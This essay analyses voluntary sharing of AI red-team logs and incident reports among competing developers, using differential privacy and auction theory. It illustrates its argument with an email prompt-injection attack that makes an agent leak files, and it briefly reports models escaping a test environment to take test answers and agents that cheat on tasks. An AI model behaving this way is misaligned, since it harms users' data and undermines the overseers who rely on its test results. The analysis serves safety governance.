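# Voluntary pooling of safety data among AI developers: privacy costs, participation constraints and competition

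## The two conditions a voluntary data pool must meet

Developers, the companies that train frontier AI models, keep records of how those models fail, both in deliberate attacks by testers and in real mishaps. A data pool is a shared collection of such records, or of summary statistics about them, to which several developers contribute. Pooling is useful because a weakness that one company finds may well exist in a rival's model too. But the contributors compete with each other, and a voluntary pool cannot force anyone to contribute. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who follow their own interests, has a theory of when people will share private data and whether they will be honest about it. That theory usually deals with thousands of patients or survey respondents, whereas a pool of AI developers might have six members.

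Suppose a developer's red team, the people it pays to make its models misbehave, finds a new way past the safeguards of an agent with access to a user's mailbox. An email containing a hidden instruction, worded in a certain way, gets the agent to send confidential files to a stranger. The attack works in 40 of the team's 300 attempts. Rivals also sell agents that read email. Should the developer put the logs of all 300 attempts into a pool where those rivals can use them?

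In 2025 outside researchers reported a real flaw of this type, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, found that the public advisories describe what happened but omit details that would show why the agent complied, such as its reasoning traces and the design of its filters. A rival would have had little information to help it test its own product for the same flaw.

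### What the records hold and whom they can hurt

A red-team log records a deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave, the model's responses and the result. An early and unusually open example is the set of 38,961 attacks by 324 paid crowdworkers that Anthropic released with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). Each record holds the full conversation, the size and type of the model under attack, the attacker's short description of the plan, the attacker's rating of its success from 0 to 4, an automatic score for the harmfulness of the replies, and an arbitrary ID number for the attacker.

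An incident report describes a real failure or near miss in testing, internal use or deployment. For agents, Ezell and colleagues want it to include the exact model and system version, the agent's tools and what they allowed it to do, and the relevant parts of the activity log. A complete log would contain the prompts, any web pages or emails the agent read, its reasoning and its actions. Much of this is sensitive, so they would let developers redact the log in the report and keep the full version for investigators. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes a lighter first report that covers the system, the context of use, the type and rough size of the harm, and suspected causes, and marks each entry as known, estimated or unknown.

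Releasing logs can hurt the users whose prompts and files they contain, and it can also hurt red-teamers. About 50 of Anthropic's crowdworkers produced some 80% of the attacks, so even an arbitrary ID number can show that one person wrote a large amount of offensive material. Ganguli and colleagues also found addresses, phone numbers and passport numbers in the transcripts, some of which the model had invented. They removed whatever an automatic filter caught and acknowledged that some might remain.

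Developers also have their own reasons not to share data. Before releasing theirs, Ganguli and colleagues worried that critics could pick out the nastiest examples for publicity, attackers could exploit weaknesses in deployed systems, and anyone could train a deliberately harmful model on the transcripts. They released the data anyway, but thought that most organisations doing such work have "strong counter-incentives to share their findings". The data were also expensive to produce. The crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. Anthropic used part of the same data to train the model that scored replies for harmlessness, which it then used to make its assistants safer. Logs can therefore help a developer improve its product as well as reveal faults, and a competitor could use them in the same way.

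The Frontier Model Forum is the industry body through which six large AI companies share safety information under a 2025 agreement. Its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, says that fears of regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage and legal liability quickly reduce the value of sharing. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) makes a similar point about intellectual property, though its evidence for under-reporting comes from the Biological Weapons Convention, not AI. It proposes replacing narrative with categories broad enough that each contains many reports. That would protect the developer in the mailbox case, but rivals would see only an entry such as "hidden instruction, email", from which nobody could build a fix.

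### Differential privacy

Deleting names protects privacy only weakly. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe how researchers identified Netflix subscribers in a set of supposedly anonymous film ratings by matching the ratings with public reviews. Someone with the right outside information can often undo the anonymity, and a rival developer has a good deal of outside information.

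Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what anyone can infer whatever else they know. Let A be a procedure that reads a dataset and publishes an output, with some randomness in how it does so. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one contributor's data. Then A is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

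$$\Pr(A(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr(A(D') \in S).$$

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy parameter. The bound also holds with D and D′ swapped, so one contributor's data can neither raise nor lower the probability of any output by more than a factor of e^ε. At ε = 0 the output does not depend on the data, so it is perfectly private but useless.

Suppose the pool publishes a single number about the mailbox attack, the count of successful attempts, and the true count is 40. Let the protected unit be one log entry (it could instead be everything one developer contributes, which is far harder to hide). Changing one entry moves the count by at most 1. To protect it, the pool adds Laplace noise: a random number from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall away exponentially on both sides. For a count, the noise x has density

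$$f(x) = \frac{\varepsilon}{2} e^{-\varepsilon |x|},$$

and its typical size is 1/ε. Say ε is 0.5 and the pool publishes 43. That result is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely if the true count is 41 as if it is 40. An observer who knows every other entry still learns rather little about the last one. A smaller ε hides the entry better and spoils the count more:

| ε | Largest change in any output's probability (factor) | Range that holds the noise 95% of the time |
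|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | ±300 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | ±30 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | ±6 |
| 1 | 2.72 | ±3 |
| 7 | about 1,100 | ±0.4 |

The table covers values of epsilon from 0.01 to 7 because *Differential Privacy*, by Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues, found values across that range in published work, often without explanation. At 7, the guarantee protects almost nothing, since rounding the published figure gives the true count 97% of the time.

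The definition appeals to economists because it covers the consequences of an output as well as the output itself. Ghosh and Roth (2011), in *Selling Privacy at Auction*, show that no later processing of the output can weaken the bound, so it applies to any event that follows from the output, such as nuisance phone calls or a refusal of health insurance. For a developer, the event might be a lawsuit. If the chance of a lawsuit is 1% without the developer's data, then at ε = 0.5 it is at most 1.65% with the data. The protection is relative, as Hsu and colleagues point out, so it protects less against harms that were already likely. At the same ε, a 40% chance could rise to 66%.

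The bound does not cover some harms. Dwork and Roth give the example of a study showing that smoking causes cancer, after which a smoker's insurance premiums go up. The smoker is worse off, but would have been just as badly off without taking part, so this is not a leak under differential privacy. The bound also does not cover harm from being seen to take part, because the argument of Hsu and colleagues requires all harm to come through the published output.

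A larger gap is that the guarantee does not cover transcripts shared word for word. The guarantee requires randomness, so a pool that shares exact transcripts has no finite ε, however carefully it deletes names. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that member companies have exchanged jailbreak repositories, which presumably contain exact text. In the mailbox case, the useful part of the log is the exact wording of the hidden instruction, which a noisy count does not contain.

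### Joining and telling the truth

A voluntary pool must persuade developers to join and then to contribute honest data. The participation constraint, or individual rationality, requires that joining leave a contributor at least as well off as staying out. In the auction that Ghosh and Roth study, each person's payment must cover their privacy cost however the random draws turn out. The data owners in that auction have no other stake in the result, but developers might learn something that makes their own models safer.

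A developer's outside option is how well off it is if it stays out, including whatever it can still learn from the pool. Hsu and colleagues assume that the study will go ahead regardless, and that each person weighs only the extra risk of being in it. That is fair for one of their examples, a survey that needs about 20,000 people to estimate a proportion to within five percentage points. It is less safe for six companies, where one refusal might deprive the pool of its best material or end it. If the pool would end, the alternative to joining is no pool. If instead the pool survives and publishes its findings to everyone, a developer that stays out gets most of the benefit without contributing. Giving only contributors access to the findings makes staying out less attractive, so the participation constraint is easier to meet without paying anyone.

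In *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, Pai and Roth (2018) are optimistic about participation when ε is small. If a person's data hardly change their prospects, a small inducement should be enough. Pai and Roth suggest money or "the joy of furthering science, or the love of filling out forms". The argument is sound, but it depends entirely on ε being small.

Incentive compatibility is the condition that a contributor does best by reporting truthfully and in full. Ghosh and Roth assume that the data are verifiable, perhaps because a hospital already has them, and that people can lie only about how much they value their privacy. Developers' data are harder to verify, because no outsider knows how many red-team logs a developer has. In the mailbox case, the developer could hand over the 260 failed attempts and withhold the 40 that worked, and every record in the pool would still be genuine. Data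 can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. The dataset that Ganguli and colleagues released omits a class of successful role-play attacks found by their own staff, which readers know only because the researchers disclosed it.

Differential privacy is only a limited safeguard against dishonest reports. If a contributor's utility runs from 0 to 1 and ε is at most 1, Pai and Roth show that a contributor can gain no more than 2ε from a false report. By the same reasoning, it can lose no more than 2ε, so when ε is small, any report serves it nearly as well as the truth. A developer that finds it tedious to prepare complete logs then has a reason to submit something quicker. Audits could restore the incentive to report honestly, but they also make joining more intrusive, so a rule that improves the data may leave the pool with fewer members.

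### The joining inequality

With a developer's other gains and losses added to payment and privacy cost, the participation constraint for developer *i* becomes

$$g_i + s_i + p_i \ge c_i + \ell_i + h_i.$$

Every term is a difference between joining and staying out:

- $g_i$ is the developer's own safety gain from the pool. If the pool's findings are worth 10 to it and it could read 8 of that in public papers anyway, $g_i$ is 2.
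- $s_i$ is the safety spillover, the benefit to the developer when rivals have fewer accidents because it joined. One agent that leaks its users' files can put customers off the others.
- $p_i$ is any payment it receives. This can be zero, or negative if there is a membership fee.
- $c_i$ is the privacy cost, the harm it expects from what others infer about it from its data. Economists often model this as ε times a value *v*.
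- $\ell_i$ is the competitive loss, the profit it forgoes because its data improve rivals' products.
- $h_i$ stands for legal and handling costs: lawyers, redaction, secure transfer, staff time.

The inequality includes harm to users and red-teamers only to the extent that this harm also hurts the developer, for instance through a lawsuit, so a pool could satisfy the inequality and still wrong these people.

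Incentive compatibility is a stricter condition: a developer must do better by contributing fully and honestly than by making any partial or false contribution or staying out. The mailbox developer might meet the condition for joining but not this one, if members get the same access whatever they send and the 40 successful logs account for most of $c_i$ and $\ell_i$.

In principle, $\ell_i$ could be counted as part of $c_i$. The bound that Ghosh and Roth prove holds for any future event and any preferences over it, and this includes a rival improving its product. If the protected unit is everything a developer contributes, a small ε therefore limits all the harm, including competitive harm, that the developer's own data can do to it through the pool's output. With 20,000 contributors, there would be little reason to separate the two terms, because the results would barely depend on any one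 contributor and both costs would shrink together.

With six contributors, one developer's logs may be a large share of the pool's data, and noise heavy enough to hide them would also hide the lesson the others joined to learn. If the pool preserves that lesson, removing names and blurring details can still lower $c_i$, since fewer people will be able to trace the mailbox flaw to its source. These steps lower $\ell_i$ much less, because a rival that repairs its agent has a better product whether or not it knows whose log led to the repair. The same repair also adds to $s_i$ by preventing an accident.

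## What AI developers share now, and what has been proposed

Six large AI companies exchange information about flaws in their models, though no law requires it. Their agreement is the closest thing to a real test of the joining inequality among competing developers. The test is imperfect because a company can sign and contribute very little, and outsiders cannot tell which companies have done so.

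### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum started in July 2023 with a mandate to set up secure channels for safety information. It later spent about a year with its members' experts and lawyers, working out what the companies could tell each other, and in March 2025 all the members signed. The Frontier Model Forum names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, only members take part, and the exchange covers three categories of information:

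- Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security. Examples are jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), other adversarial inputs, and poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Members can share who might be behind them, how they work and what technical traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, or acting autonomously.

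A contributor probably gives up more by sharing in some of these categories than in others. A report on an attacker reveals little about the contributor's own product, while a report of a vulnerability exposes a fault in it. A report on a capability may be the most sensitive commercially, since rivals learn how far a model has advanced, possibly before its release. The mailbox attack would count as an adversarial input. But the Forum also describes the exchange as narrow and aimed at risks to national security and public safety, so an attack that leaks customers' files might not qualify.

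The earliest exchanges covered work that members had already published, so contributors gave up little by sharing it with rivals. The Forum arranged briefings on this work, including OpenAI's reports on malicious users and several jailbreaks published by Anthropic, and helped to notify researchers at the other firms.

By February 2026, members had also shared security vulnerabilities, jailbreak repositories and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity that might come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. By sharing a jailbreak repository, at least one member gave its competitors something of direct practical use, because they can run the stored jailbreaks against their own models right away.

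The Forum says that the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it has not described any, and it is reporting on its own project. It has also not published how many items the members have shared, which companies contributed them, or whether anyone has held material back. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found the 2025 announcement unclear about how the exchange would be implemented and used. The Forum's 2026 documents are clearer about the kinds of material shared but not the amounts, and nothing it has published shows whether the six companies contribute equally or one supplies everything.

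The six signatures therefore show only that each company found membership worthwhile at the level of sharing it chose, which for some could be close to zero. The Forum calls the agreement voluntary, and none of its public documents mentions a minimum contribution. A company that signs and sends nothing gives up almost no privacy or competitive advantage, and it may still be able to read what the others send.

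The Frontier Model Forum does not appear to use differential privacy or payments to contributors, the tools that mechanism design would suggest. Its 2025 announcement, its two 2026 documents and its summary page, *FMF Information Sharing*, mention neither. Members rely instead on confidentiality, legal protections and limits on how recipients may use the material. Contributors are rewarded with access to what other members share, and the Forum has not said whether that access depends on how much they contribute.

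In February the Forum planned to pilot sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In May it still described this as future work. One obvious candidate is Elon Musk's company xAI. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares incident data with the industry. Admitting another developer would add information to the pool, but it would also let one more rival read what each existing contributor shares.

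### Copied models, open-source flaws and cross-testing

Developers find it easier to cooperate when they do not have to show rivals their own failures. In 2026 American developers began to work together against companies that copy their models by distillation, which means sending a model a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. To detect copiers, developers could compare suspicious accounts and query patterns. Each developer gains when another detects a copier, and the shared information does little to improve a rival's product. Much of the loss of privacy would fall on ordinary customers whose accounts happen to look suspicious.

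Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would relax antitrust law for AI developers when they warn each other about Chinese companies trying to extract data, AI systems that people can no longer control, and biological or cyber threats.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also take part in Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in June 2026. Its shared response team deals with vulnerabilities in critical open-source software. The developers depend on this software, but a developer that reports a flaw in it doesn't expose a weakness in its own models. Neither Akrites nor the work on copying is strong evidence of whether the same companies would pool their red-team logs.

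In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some safeguards outside the models relaxed. Both companies published their results that August. They gave each other access to models but did not pool logs. Each company learned how its models behaved under tests it had not designed, and publication made those findings available to others.

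Cross-testing makes weaknesses harder to hide than a data pool does. The mailbox developer could keep its 40 successful attacks out of a pool without anyone noticing, but it could not easily stop a competent outside tester from finding the same weakness. But a tester finds only what it thinks to look for, and it learns nothing about incidents inside the other company or among its customers.

### The Standards Authority and the White House accord

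On 15 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal reports that Lehane compared this with how airlines help each other on safety. eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026) traces the effort to a July proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis wanted the most powerful models to be tested before release by a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called for transparent reporting of accidents so the industry could learn from them quickly.

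The plan soon had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that they had first wanted a federal role, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The Authority's standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the accreditation of independent auditors. Nobody had yet specified its enforcement powers.

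According to a Chinese-language account by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the working group had also not decided who could be a member or whether the Authority would test models itself. The group did not expect to include Meta, or many developers of open-source models, in the first round of evaluations.

A standard for incident reports is not a data pool, and none of these accounts explains who would receive the reports or whether a rival could read them. A common format might still help a future pool, because a developer could lower its handling costs by preparing one report for several recipients.

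Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has also objected to the three companies' plan, accusing the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts the need for guardrails but asks who writes them and who gets to take part, eNCA reports. His objection would also apply to a pool. If only contributors may read the pool and larger companies decide who may join, a smaller company could be at a disadvantage.

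The White House accord has broader membership but calls for less cooperation. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its four layers of controls. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all this.

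Under these four layers, a company reports bad news about a model to its own board, not to its rivals. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, and they could use those meetings to compare incidents. Both webindia123 and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describe the provisions in detail, but neither reports any duty for companies to share logs or incident reports with each other. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start".

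### Proposals to pool incidents

The most developed plan for an incident pool is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. It comes largely from companies that secure, supply or use AI systems and does not involve the three developers behind the Standards Authority. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and taken test answers from the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Six days later a group of technology companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which proposed SAFE on 4 August. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) lists Hugging Face among the five companies that led the drafting, with Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat.

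Under the draft, an organisation would confidentially report a security incident, a misbehaving agent or a near miss. The alliance would analyse the report, notify anyone affected and check whether the same control had failed at other members. No single vendor would control the findings. The alliance would then issue recommendations based on the evidence, which could include reusable tests, rules for detecting attacks, and recommended settings (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

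SAFE would also place firmer duties on its members than those the Frontier Model Forum has publicly described. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that members would have to disclose certain mishaps and keep detailed records of them. Cybersecurity Dive mentions deadlines, such as 72 hours for notifying customers. Joining would still be voluntary, but members would have less freedom to withhold information about mishaps.

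Near misses may be the strongest reason to join a pool. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that they would be the most valuable material, because nobody publishes the case of an agent that probes a boundary and fails. Serious breaches often become public anyway. In September, for instance, OpenAI released six reports with a new framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). A developer can read reports like those without joining, so joining improves its own safety more if the pool offers near misses that are not available elsewhere.

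The main difficulty is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined when the alliance published the draft, although Amazon and Microsoft had contributed software. A company that uses an agent can describe what the agent did on its systems, but the developer is more likely to have the full reasoning trace and the model's test history. The absent developers also have little reason to join if SAFE publishes its tests and recommendations for everyone, because they could use the results and keep their own incidents private.

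The United States federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* also called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, a type of body that other sectors already use to exchange warnings about cyberattacks. The centre would circulate information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and banks. Operators would get earlier warnings in return for their own reports. This could work well for information about attackers, but the centre is not designed to store and share developers' red-team logs.

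On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for sharing information about AI incidents. Participating countries would agree on categories of incident and on what information to share, then explore ways to collect and exchange it securely, AsiaOne reports. Wong did not say what a company would get for contributing, or whether rival developers would see its reports. He noted that businesses and governments using AI also encounter serious failures and near misses. If they reported these, the pool could have thousands of contributors instead of six, and it would depend less on developers' willingness to disclose their own failures.

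Reporting to regulators does not yet ensure that developers learn from each other's incidents. OpenAI notified the European authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that EU rules do not require developers to share the lessons routinely across the industry. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news reports. Anyone can read them, so a developer gains no extra access by contributing.

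### Artefacts, narratives and statistics

The material in these arrangements takes three forms, and differential privacy suits only one of them.

| Material | Examples | Use to another developer | Can the pool add privacy noise directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefacts | Jailbreak repositories, red-team transcripts | Run the same attack on its own model | No |
| Incident narratives | SAFE reports, accounts of near misses | Check its own controls for the same failure | No |
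| Aggregate statistics | Attack success rates, incidents counted by cause | Decide which problems to work on first | Yes |

If the pool randomly changed words in an artefact such as the hidden instruction from the mailbox attack, the instruction might stop working. If it still worked, it would still reveal the attack. Random changes would also make an incident narrative false. A reader told that the agent had access to a calendar, when it had access to a mailbox, would check the wrong control.

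The pool could protect text indirectly by training a text generator on the contributors' prompts, adding noise during training, and releasing only new prompts produced by the generator. These could reproduce patterns that appear in many contributions. But the method would do badly with an attack that only one developer had found, because the noise is meant to limit the effect of any one contribution on the output.

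Statistics are much easier to protect. Developers already publish some. For example, the Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic reports how many accounts it has banned and how many appeals it has processed. A pool could sort incident narratives into common categories like those Wong wants, count the narratives in each category and add noise to the counts. None of the published plans includes adding noise.

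Suppose SAFE's members report 60 incidents in a year, and 15 of them involve an agent with more permissions than it needed. If the protected unit is one incident and ε is 0.5, the published count would fall between about 9 and 21 in 95% of cases. Readers could tell from that count that excessive permissions are a common problem, but not whether a new safeguard had cut the number from 15 to 12.

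## Putting a price on lost privacy, and what a refusal reveals

Even a noisy count reveals a little about its contributors, who may want something in return. Ghosh and Roth treat this exchange as a purchase in which an analyst pays people for the privacy they lose when their data are used in a published statistic. An accurate answer requires some loss of privacy even in a pool that pays nobody, and Ghosh and Roth work out how much.

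### An auction for privacy

Each of n contributors has a private bit, 1 for yes and 0 for no. For a developer, the bit might record whether one of its models caused a serious incident last year. The analyst wants to know how many contributors have a 1. Because the analyst can check the bits, contributors can lie only about v, the value they place on their privacy.

The cost of taking part follows from the definition of differential privacy. Let v be what a contributor expects its future to be worth, counting everything that could follow from the published figure. The contributor's data can change the probability of any event by a factor of at most e^ε, and so can change v by at most (e^ε − 1)v. When ε is small, e^ε − 1 is close to ε, so the cost is roughly εv. A contributor with a v of $1,000 would want at least $10 for the use of its data at ε = 0.01.

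The analyst also sets an accuracy target: the estimate must fall within k of the true count with a probability of at least two-thirds. (The two-thirds is arbitrary.) Ghosh and Roth prove that, for any α between 0 and 1, a differentially private mechanism that is accurate to within αn/4 must draw on a set H of contributors such that

$$\varepsilon_i \ge \frac{1}{\alpha n} \ \text{ for every } i \in H, \qquad |H| \ge (1-\alpha)\,n,$$

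where ε_i is the privacy that contributor i gives up. With 1,000 contributors and α = 0.1, an estimate accurate to within 25 needs at least 900 people, each giving up at least 0.01.

To see why, suppose that more than 100 of the 1,000 people gave up less than 0.01 each. More than 50 of them must have the same bit, say 0. Changing 50 of those zeros to ones raises the true count by 50, but it alters the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^0.5, or 1.65. The estimate was within 25 of the old count at least two-thirds of the time, so after the change it must still be within 25 of the old count at least 40% of the time. In those cases it misses the new count by more than 25, which the target allows only a third of the time.

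Taking a random sample does not avoid the bound, because everyone who might be drawn loses some privacy. The bound is also close to the best possible. If the analyst buys ε = 0.01 from exactly 900 people, it can sum their bits, add 50 as a midpoint guess for the missing 100 people, and add Laplace noise with a typical size of 100. The error then stays within about 160 two-thirds of the time. This is about six times the lower bound of 25, and the gap does not widen as the population grows.

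The analyst now has an ordinary procurement problem, which is to buy a fixed amount of a good from 900 of 1,000 possible sellers. In Ghosh and Roth's auction, everyone states their v, and the analyst buys from the 900 people with the lowest values, paying each of them what the person with the 901st-lowest value would have charged. If that person's v is $5,000, the price is $50 each and the total is $45,000. A seller with a v of $1,000 makes a $40 profit. Overstating v would not raise this seller's price and might lose the sale. Somebody with a v of $8,000 could win a sale by understating it, but would then get $50 for a loss of $80. Ghosh and Roth show that no truthful auction that buys the same amount from as many people at a single price can cost less.

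They also design an auction for an analyst with a fixed budget, in which ε depends on how many people sell. If 900 of the 1,000 sell, each gives up an ε of 0.01, but if 990 sell, each gives up 0.1, because the analyst has less missing data to allow for and so adds less noise. A developer in such a pool could not work out its own privacy cost without knowing who else would join. The required ε also rises as n falls, so each member of a pool of six would lose more privacy than a member of a larger pool.

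### Rival measures of the loss

These auctions use εv to measure what people lose, but several researchers doubt that it is the right measure. In *Is Privacy Compatible with Truthfulness?*, Xiao (2012) argues that differential privacy alone gives people too little reason to contribute, so the data may be false unless the rules also reward honesty. Xiao originally measured privacy cost by mutual information, the average number of bits that the outcome reveals about a person's private fact.

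*Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design* (Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky, 2011) objects with an example. Alice asks Bob whether he wants his sandwich on rye or wholewheat. He is equally likely to prefer either and does not want her to know which. If he answers truthfully, his answer carries one bit of information about his taste. If he tosses a coin, his answer carries none, but half the time he gets the wrong bread. In both cases, Alice sees him ask for rye with probability one-half. Unless she knows how he chooses his answers, she cannot tell honesty from a coin toss, so it is odd to assign him a privacy cost for honesty alone. The coin toss would, however, protect Bob even if Alice found out about it.

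Mutual information also treats all bits alike. Chen, Chong and colleagues (2012), in *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy*, point out that people may care much more about the leading digits of their salary than the last ones. A developer would likewise care more about outsiders learning that the mailbox attack works than about them learning whether it worked 40 times or 41.

Chen and colleagues attach the cost to the outcome that actually occurs. If a contributor's report could hardly have affected the probability of that outcome, they assume that its privacy cost is small. In symbols, the cost to contributor i of an outcome o is at most

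$$F_i\!\left(\max_{t,\,t'} \frac{\Pr(o \mid i \text{ reports } t)}{\Pr(o \mid i \text{ reports } t')}\right),$$

where F_i is a function that falls to zero as the ratio approaches 1.

The choice of privacy-cost model can make a large difference. Suppose a pool of 100 developers announces only whether more than half of them have found a certain flaw, and adds noise to the count at ε = 0.5 before it checks. If 80 report finding the flaw, the pool will announce "no" about once in 6.5 million times. If one of the 80 had denied finding it, the pool would announce "no" about once in 4 million times. Under the εv model, each developer bears a cost of half its v. Under Chen and colleagues' model, a "yes" costs each developer almost nothing, because only the very rare "no" reveals much about any one report.

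The same approach gives people a reason to be honest. A false report gains nothing unless it changes the outcome, and then the person gets a result they like less. When ε is small, that loss outweighs any privacy they gain. Chen and colleagues apply this to elections, where voters want their own candidate to win. It would carry over to a pool only if developers wanted the announcement to be correct, but a developer with the flaw might well prefer a "no".

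Chen and colleagues also criticise their own model, noting that a small change in beliefs can have a large effect if it moves a job applicant one place down a ranking and out of a job. A developer bidding for a government contract could suffer in the same way. They reply that applicants rarely know where the cut-off lies, so to them it looks like a small change in the odds. A harder problem is that the model takes everyone else's data as given. If all the voters in a precinct are known to favour the same candidate, the result reveals how each of them voted. Developers that train similar models in similar ways may share many weaknesses, so five rivals' reports of a flaw could expose a sixth developer whether or not it joins, and neither measure counts that exposure as a cost of taking part.

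Nissim and colleagues are the most cautious, accepting εv only as an upper limit on the loss. Suppose a developer has $10 billion at stake and ε is 0.1. Since e^0.1 − 1 is about 0.105, the bound allows a loss of about $1.05 billion. The true loss may be near zero if the most damaging outputs are very unlikely or if customers do not care about the published figure.

Because the true loss is unknown, Nissim and colleagues make honesty worthwhile even in the worst case. In their example, a publisher polls readers on their favourite magazine and sends each one the magazine they name. If the right magazine is worth g more to a reader than the wrong one, the reader will answer honestly if ε is below g/v. For a developer with $10 billion at stake (v) and $10 million to gain from an honest report (g), ε would have to be below 0.001. The noise in a count would then have a typical size of more than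 1,000, which is a lot to accept for protection against a loss that may never happen. Nissim and colleagues also have to set a ceiling on v. They guarantee honesty only for people below it. People above it still get differential privacy but may have reason to lie.

### How much a developer has at stake

The estimate therefore depends on v, which a developer would have to guess. In Ghosh and Roth's derivation, v reflects only events that the pool's output could influence, which for a developer might include cancelled contracts, fines, lawsuits and worse terms from investors. Using the value of the whole company would overstate the loss. If the $10 billion were the company's entire value and only $200 million of it depended on a published incident count, the company could lose at most about $21 million at ε = 0.1.

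The value also differs from record to record. Before the mailbox developer fixes its agent, news of the attack could drive customers away and attract attackers. A year after the fix, the same log might do little more than embarrass the developer.

Public tests by outsiders could lower v, since a developer loses less when a pool reveals what is already public. Suppose an independent laboratory publishes test results showing that one developer's AI agent cheats on its tasks in half of its runs and a rival's in 1%. Customers who have seen those results would learn little from a pooled statistic showing that the first agent often cheats, so its developer should have less to fear from contributing data to the pool.

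The effect could be the opposite for the rival whose agent rarely cheats, because a company with the best public score has more to lose if its internal logs look worse. A test of cheating also covers only one kind of misbehaviour, in situations that the laboratory designed. It does not show what happened inside a company or among its customers, so it would probably do little to lower the v of a near miss that no outsider has heard about. Public scores therefore lower v mainly for the facts that a pool needs least.

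### When the price gives the secret away

The auction also asks people to state their v, which can itself reveal private information. Ghosh and Roth imagine a patient who visits an oncologist and then puts a much higher value on her privacy. Anyone who sees the new value can guess the diagnosis. Similarly, a developer that suddenly demands strict secrecy for logs from its email agent gives the rest of the pool reason to suspect a problem with that agent.

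So far Ghosh and Roth have protected only the bits and let the analyst use the stated values freely. They also show that if v can be arbitrarily large, no individually rational mechanism in which people report their v can protect both v and the bits and still guarantee an error below n/2. An analyst could do about as well by always answering n/2.

The proof starts from the fact that any estimate better than that guess must depend on the data. Ghosh and Roth show that the contributors' ε values must then add up to at least ln(4/3), about 0.29, whatever their v. If every contributor had a v of $10 billion, the total bill would be at least $2.9 billion. The analyst sees the bill, so it must be differentially private too. A bill that is impossible for one set of contributors must therefore be impossible for every other set, because multiplying a zero probability by any factor still gives zero.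 So a group of people who each had a v of $100 would also cost at least $2.9 billion. Since v has no upper limit, the same argument rules out any finite bill.

An analyst can avoid the impossibility result by refusing to pay for any v above a fixed limit. But people above the limit will then stay away, and if they are the ones with something to hide, the estimate will be too low. A less pessimistic measure of privacy cost does not generally help either. *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals* (Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao, 2014) extended the impossibility result to a much wider class of costs, including some that depend on the actual database instead of the worst possible one.

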